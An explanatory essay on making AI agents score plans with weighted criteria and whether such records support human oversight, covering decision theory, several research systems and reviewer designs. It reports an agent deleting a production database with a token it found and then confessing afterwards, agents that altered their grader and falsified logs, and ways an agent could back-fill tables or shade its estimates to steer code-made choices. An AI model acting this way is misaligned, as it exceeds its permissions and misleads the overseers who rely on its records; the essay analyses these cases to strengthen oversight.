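# Making AI agents score their plans on stated criteria: does the record help oversight?

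## What does it mean for an agent to score its plans, and what is the record for?

An AI agent is a system, now usually built on a language model, that finishes tasks by using tools to take actions, such as running commands, editing files, spending money and calling other companies' software. Most tasks can be done in more than one way, and the people who run an agent can require it to compare several plans, or courses of action, before it starts and to keep the comparison on file. The agent scores every plan on a few stated criteria (decision analysts also call them "attributes"), such as time, cost or the chance of losing data. Each criterion has a weight, and the agent multiplies each score by the criterion's weight and adds up the results to get the plan's total. The stored table of plans, criteria, scores, weights and totals, with the chosen plan marked, is a score record.

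Researchers have already built language-model agents that work roughly like this. Governments and companies were using weighted scores to compare projects, sites and budgets decades earlier. The record is meant to let someone who did not make the choice approve it, question it, or find out later what went wrong. Whether it can do that depends partly on what the scores mean and partly on how agents tend to produce them.

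### The additive score

The usual way to combine the scores is also the simplest. Multiply each score by the weight of its criterion and add the results:

V(plan) = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here sᵢ is the plan's score on criterion i, and wᵢ is that criterion's weight. The weights sum to 1, so if every score is between 0 and 100, the total is too. This total is the plan's additive score, and the agent picks the plan with the highest one.

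Suppose an agent has to repair the live database that a business runs on, and it lists three plans. Plan A takes 2 hours, has a 5% chance of losing data and costs $100. Plan B takes 6 hours, has a 2% chance of losing data and costs $300. Plan C takes 10 hours, has a 1% chance of losing data and costs $200. None of these plans is dominated, meaning that no other plan matches or beats it on every criterion, so choosing one requires deciding which criteria matter more.

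Hours, percentages and dollars do not add, so the agent first converts them. On each criterion it gives 0 to the worst value in the list and 100 to the best, and places the remaining plan in proportion. The chance of data loss runs from 5% down to 1%, a span of four points. Plan B, at 2%, has covered three of the four and scores 75. With weights of 0.3 for time, 0.5 for data loss and 0.2 for cost, the record would look like this:

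| Plan | Time (weight 0.3) | Chance of data loss (weight 0.5) | Cost (weight 0.2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 hours: 100 | 5%: 0 | $100: 100 | 50 |
| B | 6 hours: 50 | 2%: 75 | $300: 0 | 52.5 |
| C (chosen) | 10 hours: 0 | 1%: 100 | $200: 50 | 60 |

Plan C's total is 0.3 × 0 + 0.5 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 = 60. It wins even though it is the slowest plan and scores zero on time, because an additive score lets strength on one criterion make up for weakness on another. The UK Department for Communities and Local Government's manual for officials, *Multi-criteria analysis* (2009), has a worked example with the same result, in which a family scores seven toasters. The winning toaster has the most drawbacks of the seven and scores zero for them. An overseer who finds some weakness intolerable needs a veto, which is a limit on one criterion that rules out a plan whatever its other scores.

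The table uses a local scale, whose ends are the worst and best values among the plans being compared. A fixed scale, which the manual calls "global", has ends that somebody sets in advance and that don't depend on the list of plans. In the manual's example, officials score schemes on the number of new jobs they create in a region. If the officials judge that any such scheme will create between 200 and 1,000 jobs, a scheme that creates 600 scores 50, regardless of the other schemes. Plan C's zero for time means only that it is the slowest of these three plans, not that ten hours is a bad time for a database repair.

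Ratios of scores can also mislead. The scores are on an interval scale, like temperature in Celsius, where differences are meaningful but the zero is arbitrary, so plan C, at 60, is not 20% better than plan A, at 50. This is one reason to keep the hours, percentages and dollars in the record beside the scores, since those are the numbers a reader can check against the facts.

### What the formula assumes

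The theory behind the formula is multi-attribute value theory, whose standard text is Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). Adding up weighted scores is legitimate only if an additive value function can represent the person's preferences. For three or more criteria, Smith and Dyer's *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* (2021) states that such a function exists if and only if the criteria are mutually preferentially independent. This means that the trade-offs the person would accept within any group of criteria don't depend on the levels of the criteria outside it.

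A weighted sum cannot represent some preferences. Suppose an overseer would pay an extra $200 to finish the repair four hours sooner when the data are almost certainly safe, but would pay nothing for speed when the chance of loss is one in three, because the staff would probably face days of recovery work anyway. The amount the overseer would pay to save time depends on the risk of data loss, so no fixed weights can reproduce these preferences. The UK manual uses the example of a trifle. The pleasure of eating one depends on the proportions of jelly, custard and sponge, so a weighted sum of the amounts will not rank trifles correctly. The manual's test is to ask whether one could score the options on each criterion without knowing their scores on the others.

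Preferential independence guarantees that a correct additive function exists, but not that people will find it by scoring each criterion separately, which is what nearly everybody does. Smith and Dyer build their paper around their own disagreement about this. Smith first held that preferential independence suffices, and Dyer replied with this distinction. Their example is a person who values a life by multiplying its quality, the square root of its length and a term for consumption. These preferences pass the independence condition, since taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If asked which quality of life lies halfway in value between 0.2 and 1, the person would naturally say 0.6. In the correct additive function, the halfway point is about 0.45, because the person would give up as many years of life to go from 0.2 to 0.45 as to go from 0.45 to 1. An analyst who uses 0.6, and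 treats the other criteria the same way, ends up with a formula that can rank the options in the wrong order.

So a table filled in column by column, like the one for the database, rests on the stronger assumption that the value of a gain on one criterion does not depend on the others. This is the assumption people usually have in mind when they describe the method. Cutting the risk from 5% to 2% must be an equally large improvement whether the repair takes two hours or ten. The assumption is probably harmless over ranges as narrow as those in the example. It becomes less believable as the plans differ more from each other, which is when an overseer would most like help.

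The table also treats the chance of losing data as a property of each plan, like its price. A full decision-theoretic analysis would assign probabilities to the possible outcomes and weigh how good or bad each one is. The shortcut is reasonable if every loss would be about equally bad, but much less reasonable if plan A risks an hour of records and plan C risks all of them.

### Logs and explanations

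Overseers without a score record usually rely on a log of what the agent did and whatever the agent writes when someone asks it why. A case from April 2026 provides good examples of both. Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses.

Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives an account from Railway, which hosted the database, and prints the command that did the damage, a single authenticated request to delete one storage volume. The request looks the same as one from an ordinary deployment script, and Railway's system treated it like one. The command doesn't show that the agent had found an access token on the user's machine, that the token gave access to the entire account, or that the agent was trying to fix something unrelated. Those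 facts had to come from elsewhere.

Logs designed for agents can hold more than this. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026), a catalogue of design patterns for agent software, gives a sample entry with fields for the time, session, action and phase, and asks developers to record why the agent acted as well as what it did. *Auditable Agents* (2026) warns that a dashboard with every prompt and tool name may still lack the approvals, the caller's identity and any guarantee that nobody has altered the entries. Even a log that included all of these could leave out the plans the agent did not choose.

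*An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) reports the account of PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. He says the agent didn't ask for confirmation before the deletion. When he asked it afterwards to explain itself, it wrote a confession that listed the safety rules it had broken and said it should have asked first or found a non-destructive solution. The confession is striking but rather weak evidence. The agent wrote it for a reader who was plainly looking for an admission of fault, and nobody can tell from it whether the agent had considered a non-destructive solution before the deletion or thought of one while apologising.

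A score record from before the deletion could have shown whether the agent misjudged the risk of losing data or gave that risk too little weight, which can't be determined from the log and the confession. If the agent had put the chance of data loss at zero, its estimate was wrong because it had mistaken a live volume for a disposable one. Abdelwahab remarks that agents often fail to register the difference between production and test systems. If it had instead put the chance at 90% and given data loss a weight of 0.05, the estimate was sound but the priorities were terrible. A bad estimate calls for better information, while bad priorities call for different instructions or training. This is the best argument for a table over a paragraph of prose, though it holds only if the agent's scores influenced its choice.

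The table would not have stopped the deletion unless somebody had read it in time. Railway's own remedy was to make deletions through its programming interface reversible for 48 hours, as they already were in its dashboard, and that protects the data whatever the agent's reasons. (Railway did get PocketOS's data back.)

### Three uses

One proposed use of such records is to have a person read the table before a plan runs. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which includes a companion report on managing agents, the major platforms have converged on a common pattern: the agent pauses before a consequential action, presents structured information to a person, and resumes only on an explicit, recorded decision. In the database case, the overseer would see the table shortly before plan C starts and could ask whether its advantages over plan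 B, one percentage point less risk and a saving of $100, justify taking four more hours. A log would still be empty at that point, so it could not prompt that question. But this reader is in a hurry, and the companion report cites both Anthropic and Perplexity on approval fatigue, in which people who see many such requests begin to approve them with little scrutiny.

If plan C runs and the data are lost anyway, the record has a different reader, an investigator who wants to reconstruct one decision. The companion report advises developers to log the agent's reasoning, explicitly including rejected plans, which comes close to asking for a score record. European law requires less. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events, and Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee them effectively. But as *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points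 out, keeping a log is not the same duty as enabling oversight, and the Act sets no format for the log of an agent's session. When the agent filled in the table matters a great deal to an investigator, because a table completed after the failure has the same defect as the PocketOS confession.

A third use of the record is finding patterns across many decisions. An investigator can't tell from one lost database that an estimate of 1% was wrong, however detailed the record, because a 1% chance comes up about once in a hundred times. With several hundred records, the investigator can check the estimates against the results. If an agent wrote "1%" in 300 repairs and lost data in 15 of them, its estimates were too low by a factor of five. This may be the use for which numbers have the clearest advantage over prose, because written explanations can't be averaged.

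*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) proposes "decision journals" for auditing, incident analysis and improving the agent. That may be too much for one document. The person approving a plan needs something short, while the investigator wants all the information the agent had. The analyst studying 300 repairs needs scores that mean the same thing in every repair. Scores on a local scale don't, because they depend on which plans are being compared. Plan B's 75 for data loss would change if plan A were not on the list.

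### What would make a record useful

Whether a score record serves any of these people comes down to four questions that experiments and case histories can answer.

Scores and weights have no fixed meaning outside the analysis they were made for. The UK manual describes its scoring ruler as "good only within the confines of this particular MCA" (multi-criteria analysis). Weights depend on where the scales begin and end, so the half of the total weight given to data loss in the example would mean something different if those endpoints changed. If redrawing a scale or adding a plan to the list changes the winner, the reader needs to know that before trusting the total.

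An agent's scores and weights may not reflect what drove its choice. In the procedure that the manual recommends, officials, outside experts and the people affected argue over the options, criteria and scores, often with an impartial facilitator, and the decision is a separate step. An agent can do all of this alone in a few seconds. The arithmetic doesn't prevent it from choosing plan C first and then producing weights under which plan C scores highest. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Anthropic research suggesting that models' written reasoning does not always faithfully reflect their underlying reasoning.

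The manual warns that experts with a stake in the outcome may shade their ratings, perhaps without noticing. An agent is in a similar position if its plans go ahead only when the table looks safe, or if its developers train it on the quality of its tables. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) reports that in July 2026 agents under evaluation altered the scorer that graded them and falsified their own activity logs. It concludes that the system watching an agent, never the agent itself, should write the record of what the agent did. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) notes that agents often record their own approvals, and says that anyone who makes a claim about an agent should name the records that would settle it and who writes them. A separate system can record that a command ran, how long it took and what it cost. It is harder to avoid relying on the agent for the estimate of 1%, and also for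 the weight of 0.5 unless the overseers set it themselves.

The table may or may not help reviewers make better decisions. The Singapore companion report separates auditability, whether people can reconstruct what an agent did, from legibility, whether they can understand it. A record might do well on auditability but badly on legibility. It might even do harm, because a neat column of totals could reassure a reviewer who would have been suspicious of a rambling paragraph. Researchers at Google DeepMind, whom the report also cites, expect attackers to use benign-looking summaries to give reviewers this kind of false reassurance. A fair test would compare reviewers who have the table with reviewers who have only the log or a prose explanation, and count both the bad plans they stop and the good plans they stop by mistake.

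## How have language-model agents been made to score their options?

An agent's recorded scores may determine which plan it carries out, or they may only describe a plan it has already picked. That depends on how developers divide the work between the language model, which can read a situation and make estimates, and ordinary code, which does arithmetic on the numbers it gets. Since 2024, researchers have tried several divisions. Most of their systems only recommend an option to a person, but an agent could use any of them to choose its own plan.

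### DeLLMa

*DeLLMa* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) uses expected utility theory instead of weighted criteria. The theory values an option by averaging the value of its possible outcomes, with likelier outcomes counting for more. The model first lists unknown factors that could affect the user's goal, with a few plausible values for each. It gives every value one of six labels, from "very likely" to "very unlikely". Code converts the labels into probabilities, treats the factors as independent and draws a sample of possible futures. Each imagined outcome pairs one option with one future, and the model ranks these outcomes in batches by how well they meet the goal. Code then turns the rankings into scores by fitting a Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical method for deriving scores from pairwise comparisons. Finally, code averages the scores for each option and picks the option with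 the highest average.

For the database repair, the model might forecast whether last night's backup is intact and then rank "plan A with a broken backup" against "plan C with a good one". This is closer to a full decision-theoretic analysis than a table that scores the chance of losing data as just another criterion, like price.

Liu and colleagues had DeLLMa pick the most lucrative of up to seven fruits for a Californian farmer, using a US Department of Agriculture report from September 2021. They also had it pick one of up to seven stocks to buy on December 1, 2023 and sell at the end of the month. DeLLMa improved accuracy by up to 40% over asking GPT-4 directly, taking a majority vote over several of its answers, or prompting it to reason step by step. It also beat o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, by 73.3% to 33.3% on fruit and 64.2% to 35.0% on stocks.

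These margins are less reliable than they look. Each task's 120 problems are the possible subsets of the same seven options, and a single harvest or a single month of trading determines all the correct answers. Knowing only which fruit did best is enough to answer 63 of the 120.

Liu and colleagues promise "human auditability", which they define as the ability to explain decisions and verify their quality. Their evidence is an abridged decision tree that shows the sampled futures and utilities. They measured accuracy, the calibration of the forecasts, and how often the model's preferences matched the authors' own (70.4% of the time for GPT-4). They did not test whether someone reading the tree could spot a bad decision.

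In a side experiment, they replaced GPT-4's forecasts with equal probabilities for every value, and accuracy on the fruit task fell only from 60.0% to 58.3%. With Claude 3, it fell further, from 40.8% to 32.5%. An auditor who carefully checked GPT-4's forecasts would therefore have been checking a part of the record that made little difference to the model's accuracy.

### DecisionFlow

*DecisionFlow* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that produces something much closer to a score record. The model reads a description of a situation and fills in a table of options and attributes, such as each patient's injuries. It gives every entry a weight, and entries weighted below a cutoff drop out. For instance, if the instructions call for fairness, a patient's military rank should drop out. The model then turns the remaining entries into numbers, writes down the sum to maximise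 and any constraints (such as only one patient can have the operating room), and picks the option with the highest total. A final call to the model produces a written rationale.

The main test used 200 medical dilemmas in which the model had to show a high or low degree of some value, such as fairness or risk aversion. GPT-4o reached 79.3% with DecisionFlow and 69.6% with the best alternative. On DeLLMa's fruit and stock problems, the averages were 70.7% and 60.0%. The gains were much smaller for some other models, and Llama 3.1 8B did about as well without the method. DeLLMa itself averaged between 31% and 35% with GPT-4o, compared with about 65% in the published results for GPT-4. The lower figures come from a competitor's rerun, which may not show DeLLMa at its best, but a design that works with one model evidently needs testing again on the next.

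Chen and colleagues also had three annotators check the intermediate steps in 80 cases. The annotators accepted 95% of the extracted tables, 93% of the objective functions and 94% of the final decisions, but only 80% of the results from the weighting and filtering step. The overall figure was 70%. This check is the closest any study in this group comes to testing auditability, because people read the steps and found errors in them. However, it measured how often the steps were right, not whether reading them would have led anyone to stop a wrong decision.

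In one of the paper's worked examples, a paramedic can save either a badly injured young woman or the suspected bomber. The model multiplies the woman's chance of survival by 0.85 and the bomber's by 0.9. An auditor ought to catch this difference, because an additive score uses the same weight for a criterion across all options, but DecisionFlow allows a separate weight for each. The different weights did not affect the result in this example, but they could in the database case. Raising the weight of data loss from 0.5 to 0.61 for plan B alone takes its total from 52.5 to 60.75, just above plan C's 60, with no change to the scores.

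The rationale deserves less trust than the table because it comes from a model call made after the decision. Chen and colleagues criticise language models for constructing explanations after the fact, yet they describe their own rationale as faithful without testing whether it is.

### The analytic hierarchy process

People find it hard to assign a weight like 0.3 directly. In the analytic hierarchy process, which Thomas Saaty set out in a 1980 book, they instead compare criteria two at a time. They rate each pair on a scale from 1, meaning the two criteria matter equally, to 9, meaning one matters far more than the other. The reverse comparison gets the reciprocal.

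The database weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 imply that data loss matters 1.67 times as much as time and 2.5 times as much as cost, and that time matters 1.5 times as much as cost. The scale has only whole numbers and their reciprocals, so an agent might round these ratios up to 2, 3 and 2:

| | Data loss | Time | Cost | Resulting weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data loss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.54 |
| Time | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 0.30 |
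| Cost | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.16 |

Dividing each entry by the sum of its column and then averaging each row gives the weights, which together are called the priority vector. The columns here add up to 1.83, 3.5 and 6, so the top row becomes 0.55, 0.57 and 0.50, which average to 0.54. Rounding has changed the weights slightly, but plan C still ranks first.

The comparisons in the table don't quite agree. If data loss matters twice as much as time, and time twice as much as cost, then data loss should matter four times as much as cost, and the agent said three. The consistency check measures such gaps. One multiplies the matrix by the weights, divides each result by the corresponding weight and averages, which gives a number called λmax. With perfectly consistent judgments about n criteria, λmax equals n. The consistency ratio is

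CR = (λmax − n) / ((n − 1) × RI)

where RI, the random index, is a reference value based on randomly filled matrices (0.58 for three criteria). In the example λmax is 3.009 and the ratio is about 0.008, far below the usual limit of 0.1. If the agent had said that cost matters three times as much as data loss, its judgments would have gone round in a circle and the ratio would have been above 0.6. The check finds careless judgments, not wrong ones. An agent that consistently put cost far ahead of the data would pass.

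The full method compares the plans in the same way under each criterion, then adds up the results. It has a known weakness when someone adds a plan to the list.

In *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models*, Han, Benamara and Zaraté (2026) had models carry out the whole process on legal questions, such as what type of trademark "Salt" would be for packages of sodium chloride. For comparison, pairs of law students did the same exercise after lengthy training. Han and colleagues discarded 12 of the students' 20 sets of annotations because the criteria were invalid or inconsistent, which left 60 questions. The table gives each model's percentage accuracy on those questions. The ordinary prompt includes a few solved examples and doesn't mention the process. Of the two teams of agents, one has fixed roles for summarising, proposing criteria, weighting and deciding,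 and the other has a coordinating agent that creates the roles.

| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 68.3 | 68.3 | 71.7 | 73.3 |
| Whole process in one prompt | 66.7 | 53.3 | 63.3 | 78.3 |
| Process in three turns | 43.3 | 43.3 | 66.7 | 70.0 |
| Team with fixed roles | 36.7 | 66.7 | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| Team that sets its own roles | not run | not run | 65.0 | 81.7 |

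Only GPT-4o-mini gained from the process, by at most about five questions out of 60. All four models are small and date from 2024 or earlier, so a current model would probably follow the steps more reliably.

Han and colleagues fault earlier studies for omitting systematic consistency checks, but they report consistency ratios only for the students and none for the models. They also had another language model judge which method's criteria came closest to the students'. For GPT-4o-mini, the three-turn version was judged closest on 40 of 75 questions and the single prompt on 13, even though the single prompt got more answers right. Sensible-looking criteria may therefore be a poor reason for a reviewer to approve a record. Han and colleagues use "transparent" to mean that criteria, weights and an explanation appear in the output, but they did not test what readers could do with them.

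### Leaving the sums to code

Question-Option-Criteria (QOC) began as a notation for recording why designers chose one design over another. It consists of a question, options, and weighted criteria for judging them. Jansen and Pehlke (2025), in *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes*, give the notation to several agents, each playing a stakeholder. The agents propose options and criteria, the system merges duplicates, and the agents fill in weights and scores. A fixed procedure then adds up the weighted scores. Jansen and Pehlke describe an "explainability barrier" with the model's opaque reasoning below it and the procedure above it, and they aim to move as much of the decision as possible above the barrier.

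They use "auditable" to mean that anyone can recompute the result, see which criterion influenced it most, and look for agents whose scores are outliers. They concede that the reasoning behind each score remains opaque.

Jansen and Pehlke ran seven models with QOC on 102 investment proposals and compared the models' decisions with votes already cast by the members of a decentralised autonomous organisation, a group that votes online on how to spend shared funds. GPT-5 agreed with the members on 53 proposals, while approving everything would have matched them on 70. Jansen and Pehlke argue that wrongly approving a proposal is ten times as bad as wrongly rejecting one. With errors weighted that way, GPT-5 had the lowest total of the seven models, 76, but rejecting every proposal would have given a lower total, 70. Jansen and Pehlke didn't run the models without QOC, so we can't tell from these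 results whether it helped.

*On Large Language Models as Data Sources for Policy Deliberation* (Bina, Luong and colleagues, 2025) is a climate study in which people chose 13 local policies and 11 criteria. GPT-4 scored each policy on each criterion from 1 to 10, one question at a time, and explained its answers. A standard method called TOPSIS then ranked the policies, weighting the criteria equally, by how close each came to an imaginary policy with the best score on every criterion and how far it was from one with the worst.

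Members of the lab, mostly students, had scored 11 of the same policies on nine of the criteria. Under the same ranking method, their top four policies matched GPT-4's exactly, but the bottom four had only congestion charges in common. Food rescue programmes came fifth out of 11 in the lab's ranking and tenth in GPT-4's. Bina and colleagues describe this as rough agreement and conclude that the scores can serve as a first draft for people to argue over, but they make no claim about auditing.

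Even so, Bina and colleagues may have produced the most useful record of the five, because they kept the full explanation behind every score. GPT-4 gave a ban on petrol leaf blowers 6 out of 10 for helping a town adapt to climate change, and 4 to 5 for reducing emissions. In explaining the first score, it wrote that the ban was mainly about reducing emissions, so the two scores seem to be the wrong way round. Bina and colleagues print both answers and find them sensible, but the explanations give readers grounds to disagree. Readers probably would not notice the problem from the scores alone.

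### Who picks the winner

In all these designs the scores come before the choice, but they don't always determine it. The final agent in Han and colleagues' fixed-role team receives the options, the weights and an instruction to name the best option and briefly explain why, but nothing makes its answer follow from the arithmetic. DecisionFlow also lets the model make the final choice. In one error that Chen and colleagues report, the model calculated totals of 1.26 and 1.17 for two strategies and chose the one with 1.17. When they had GPT-4o do all the steps in one reply, it argued in one case for operating on patient B but answered patient A.

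An agent can also choose first and fill in the table afterwards, and the finished table looks the same as one filled in before the choice. A trusted timestamp can show that the table existed before the repair began, but not that it existed before the agent chose.

The scores in the table determine the choice only if code makes it. In DeLLMa, a program picks the option with the highest number, and a program could do the same with QOC or TOPSIS. Anyone can rerun the program on the stored numbers to confirm that they lead to the option it picked. If the agent has tools, the program must also control which plan the agent carries out. For example, if code picks plan C but the agent has direct access to the database, the agent can still run plan B.

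Having code calculate the final result may reduce accuracy somewhat. Chen and colleagues tested this using DecisionFlow's weights and filtered table. On the fruit and stock problems, GPT-4o averaged 60.0% when code calculated the result and 70.7% when the model made the final choice, while Llama 3.1 8B did about equally well either way. The paper describes the code version only briefly, so the gap may have other causes. But perhaps GPT-4o sometimes disregarded a poor table and made a better choice. That would improve the decision but make the record less useful, since the recorded numbers would no longer explain what the agent did.

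Even when code makes the choice, the agent still influences it by supplying the scores. Suppose the agent favours plan B and reports a 1.3% chance of losing data, when its honest estimate is 2%. Plan B's score for data loss rises from 75 to 92.5 and its total from 52.5 to 61.25, which beats plan C. The code does the arithmetic correctly and picks plan B, and an overseer couldn't tell from the table that 1.3% was the wrong number. This can happen without scheming, because a model that already leans towards a plan may estimate generously.

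Some designs make it harder for a model to adjust its scores to favor an option it already prefers. Bina and colleagues asked GPT-4 about one policy and one criterion at a time, so no question included a total it could aim for. In DeLLMa the model never writes down a utility, though a model that favored one option, such as avocados, could still rank that option's outcomes high in every batch. A more thorough remedy is to have someone or something other than the agent that proposed the plan score it.

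### Separating planners from reviewers

Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford, made a general case for this in *The Open Agency Model*, before most of these systems existed. He contrasts a single opaque agent, which forms its plans internally and then acts on them, with an "open agency", where some models generate varied plans, others criticise and compare them, and others carry out the chosen plan in small steps under budgets and deadlines. Equally capable models could fill all these roles. Plans have to be written out because other components must act on them, and a poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection. Drexler's main claim is that if each component usually does roughly what people intend, the others can contain its failures.

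One commenter replied that a system can drift towards bad goals even if every component is well behaved, as corporations made up of good people sometimes do. The commenter added that a written plan can still be deceptive, so overseers would also have to examine the model's internal activity while it plans. Another pointed to the pressure inside such a system to win larger budgets. A defender answered that there is strong pressure the other way, because a lying model's answer will differ from those of the 10 or 20 other models given the same question, and the difference goes into a log that people may read. That argument works best if the models don't share the same faults.

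Another objection is that choosing among plans conveys little about what a person wants. Even picking one proposal out of four billion conveys only 32 bits of information, while a proposal for a serious task contains thousands. By the same calculation, choosing among plans A, B and C conveys less than 1.6 bits. The commenter would rather have people give repeated feedback while the plans take shape. Criteria and weights partly solve the problem if the overseers write them, because they express preferences that apply to plans nobody has proposed yet.

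Seth Herd's *Internal Independent Review for Language Model Agent Alignment* (2023) turned the idea into a procedure for a single agent. Before the agent acts, fresh copies of a language model, which haven't seen the discussion that produced the plan, answer scripted questions about how the plan could fail and what its worst side effect might be. Other copies estimate how likely each failure is, and code averages their estimates. If the average is too high for the severity of the harm, the agent must revise the plan or ask a person. For plan C, three copies might put the chance of losing data at 1%, 1% and 10%. The average is 4%, so under a limit of 3% the repair would have to wait, although the agent's own estimate of 1% would have allowed it.

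Herd expected developers to adopt such reviews willingly, since checking whether a plan will work is useful anyway and the same review can also check whether it is safe. A later essay, *System 2 Alignment*, repeats that the added overhead is low. DecisionFlow suggests that the overhead depends on the job. Its chain of calls took about 28 seconds per medical dilemma, against about 2 seconds for ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The delay hardly matters for a six-hour repair, but it would for an agent that makes hundreds of small decisions an hour.

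Herd acknowledged several weaknesses. A plan can contain text that sways its reviewers, such as an assurance that it is very safe and beneficial. Models don't always follow the reasoning they write down. Developers will be tempted to weaken a review that vetoes too many plans. Herd was somewhat reassured that an agent without further reinforcement learning (training by reward) is under no direct pressure to deceive its reviewers. One reader replied that developers would train the whole loop by reward anyway because it makes agents more capable, and such training has since become common. Herd also acknowledged that language models have blind spots, and copies of one model are likely to share them. If three fresh copies all mistake a live volume for a disposable one, averaging their estimates won't correct the error.

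## Where do the weights come from, and what do they mean?

A weight expresses what somebody wants, so an auditor can't check it against what happened, as they could check an agent's estimates of data loss over several hundred repairs. A weight also has a meaning only together with the range of values that its scale covers. The weights in the database example, 0.5 for data loss, 0.3 for time and 0.2 for cost, therefore don't by themselves establish that data loss matters most.

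### Weights as prices

The scale for data loss runs from 5% down to 1%, so its weight of 0.5 covers four percentage points, or 0.125 per point. The 0.3 for time covers the eight hours between the slowest plan and the fastest, or 0.0375 per hour. Dividing 0.125 by 0.0375 gives 3.3, so the record treats one point of risk as worth 3.3 hours. The 0.2 for cost covers $200, or 0.001 per dollar, which prices a point of risk at $125 and an hour at $37.50. These prices are trade-off rates: how much of one criterion the weights and scales give up for one unit of another. For straight-line scales like these,

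price of one unit of i, in units of j = (wᵢ / rangeᵢ) ÷ (wⱼ / rangeⱼ)

A reviewer has almost no basis for accepting or rejecting "0.5", but can judge a price. At $125 a point, losing the whole database for certain would be worth $12,500. If the business would really pay $1 million to avoid that, a point is worth about $10,000 and the record undervalues the data by a factor of 80. (Plan C, the safest of the three, would then win by much more.)

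The price of an hour matters more in this case. Compared with plan A, plan C avoids four points of risk, worth $500, but takes eight more hours, worth $300, and costs $100 more, so it is better by $100. If an hour were worth more than $50, plan A would be better. Someone who knows the business can probably say whether an hour of repair costs it more or less than $50. Asking whether the weight for time should have been 0.3 or 0.36 is the same question, but I doubt that anyone could answer it in that form.

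### Three ways to ask

The quickest way to get weights is to ask for importance directly. A person or an agent might give data loss 10 points, time 6 and cost 4, and dividing by the total of 20 gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The respondent doesn't need to know anything about the plans, and might well give the same ratings if the plans' risks of data loss ranged only from 1% to 1.1%. *Best-Worst Disaggregation* (2024) explains that in *multi-attribute value theory* the ratio between two weights is a rate of substitution, not a comparison of importance in this loose sense.

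Swing weighting bases the weights on the range of values listed for each criterion. The respondent imagines a plan with the worst listed value on every criterion, one that takes ten hours, has a 5% chance of losing data and costs $300. They then choose the criterion they would most like to move to its best listed value. Suppose they choose to cut the risk to 1%. That swing gets 100 points, and they score the others relative to it, say 60 for saving eight hours and 40 for saving $200. Dividing each score by the total of 200 gives the same three weights as before, but each weight now refers to a specific improvement.

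To answer a trade-off question, the respondent finds two changes that are equally good. For example, starting from the same bad plan, what cut in the risk of data loss would be as good as finishing in two hours instead of ten? If the answer is 2.4 points, from 5% to 2.6%, then time gets 2.4/4, or 0.6, of the weight of data loss. If saving $200 is as good as a cut of 1.6 points, cost gets 0.4 of that weight. Scaled to sum to 1, the three weights are again 0.5 for data loss, 0.3 for time and 0.2 for cost. The answers are already close to exchange rates, since 2.4 points for eight hours is 3.3 hours a point. But these questions are harder to answer, and turning the answers into weights requires knowing or assuming the shape of each scale.

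The answers agree in this example by design. Real respondents tend to give different weights when the method changes, and the biggest known reason is that they neglect the range.

### Do people allow for the range?

Suppose plan A had a 9% chance of losing data instead of 5%. The range would double to eight points, so someone who still thinks a point is worth $125 should give data loss more weight. If the range grows by a factor T, a weight w should become

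w′ = Tw / (Tw + 1 − w)

Here the adjusted weight is 1/1.5, or 0.67, and the weights on time and cost fall to 0.20 and 0.13. A respondent who leaves the weight at 0.5 halves the price of a point to $62.50, probably without noticing.

*Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives* (Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt, 1978) tested whether people make this adjustment. Twenty psychology students weighted six criteria for choosing an apartment and six for siting a natural gas plant. They then did both again with a different range for one criterion, such as break-ins per year. The instructions told them to take ranges into account. Only 19 of the 40 revised weights moved in the right direction, about what guessing would produce, and only one was correct.

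The changes in range were modest, so Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt tried a much simpler problem with 69 other students. Three cars differed only in petrol mileage and how heavy they were, and mileage had a weight of two-thirds. If every car's mileage doubled, the weight for mileage should rise to 0.8. In one group of 34 students, 24 answered that the weight should not change and five gave exactly the right answer. A second group was told that a change was needed, and among those who gave usable answers, 14 moved the weight the wrong way and seven moved it the right way. That wording seems to have confused people, so the first group is better evidence.

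Later researchers measured the adjustment with an index that is 1.0 when people adjust their weights fully and 0 when they don't adjust at all. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) used it to compare methods. In the task, as described in *Measuring value tradeoffs* (Baron, 2000), respondents weighed a job's starting salary, from $25,000 to $35,000, against its vacation days, which ran either from 10 to 20 or from 5 to 25. The table pairs Fischer's results, as reported in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009), with the matching question for the database.

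| Method | Question for the database repair | Range-sensitivity index |
|---|---|---|
| Direct importance | How important is time, compared with data loss? | 0.12 |
| Swing weighting | How much is saving eight hours worth, compared with cutting the risk from 5% to 1%? | 0.62 |
| Trade-off | What cut in risk would be as good as saving eight hours? | 0.63 to 0.78 |

Fischer's explanation is that the more a question makes people compare gains on different criteria, the more they allow for ranges. But trade-off questions have their own bias. They gave the most important criterion more weight than the other two methods did.

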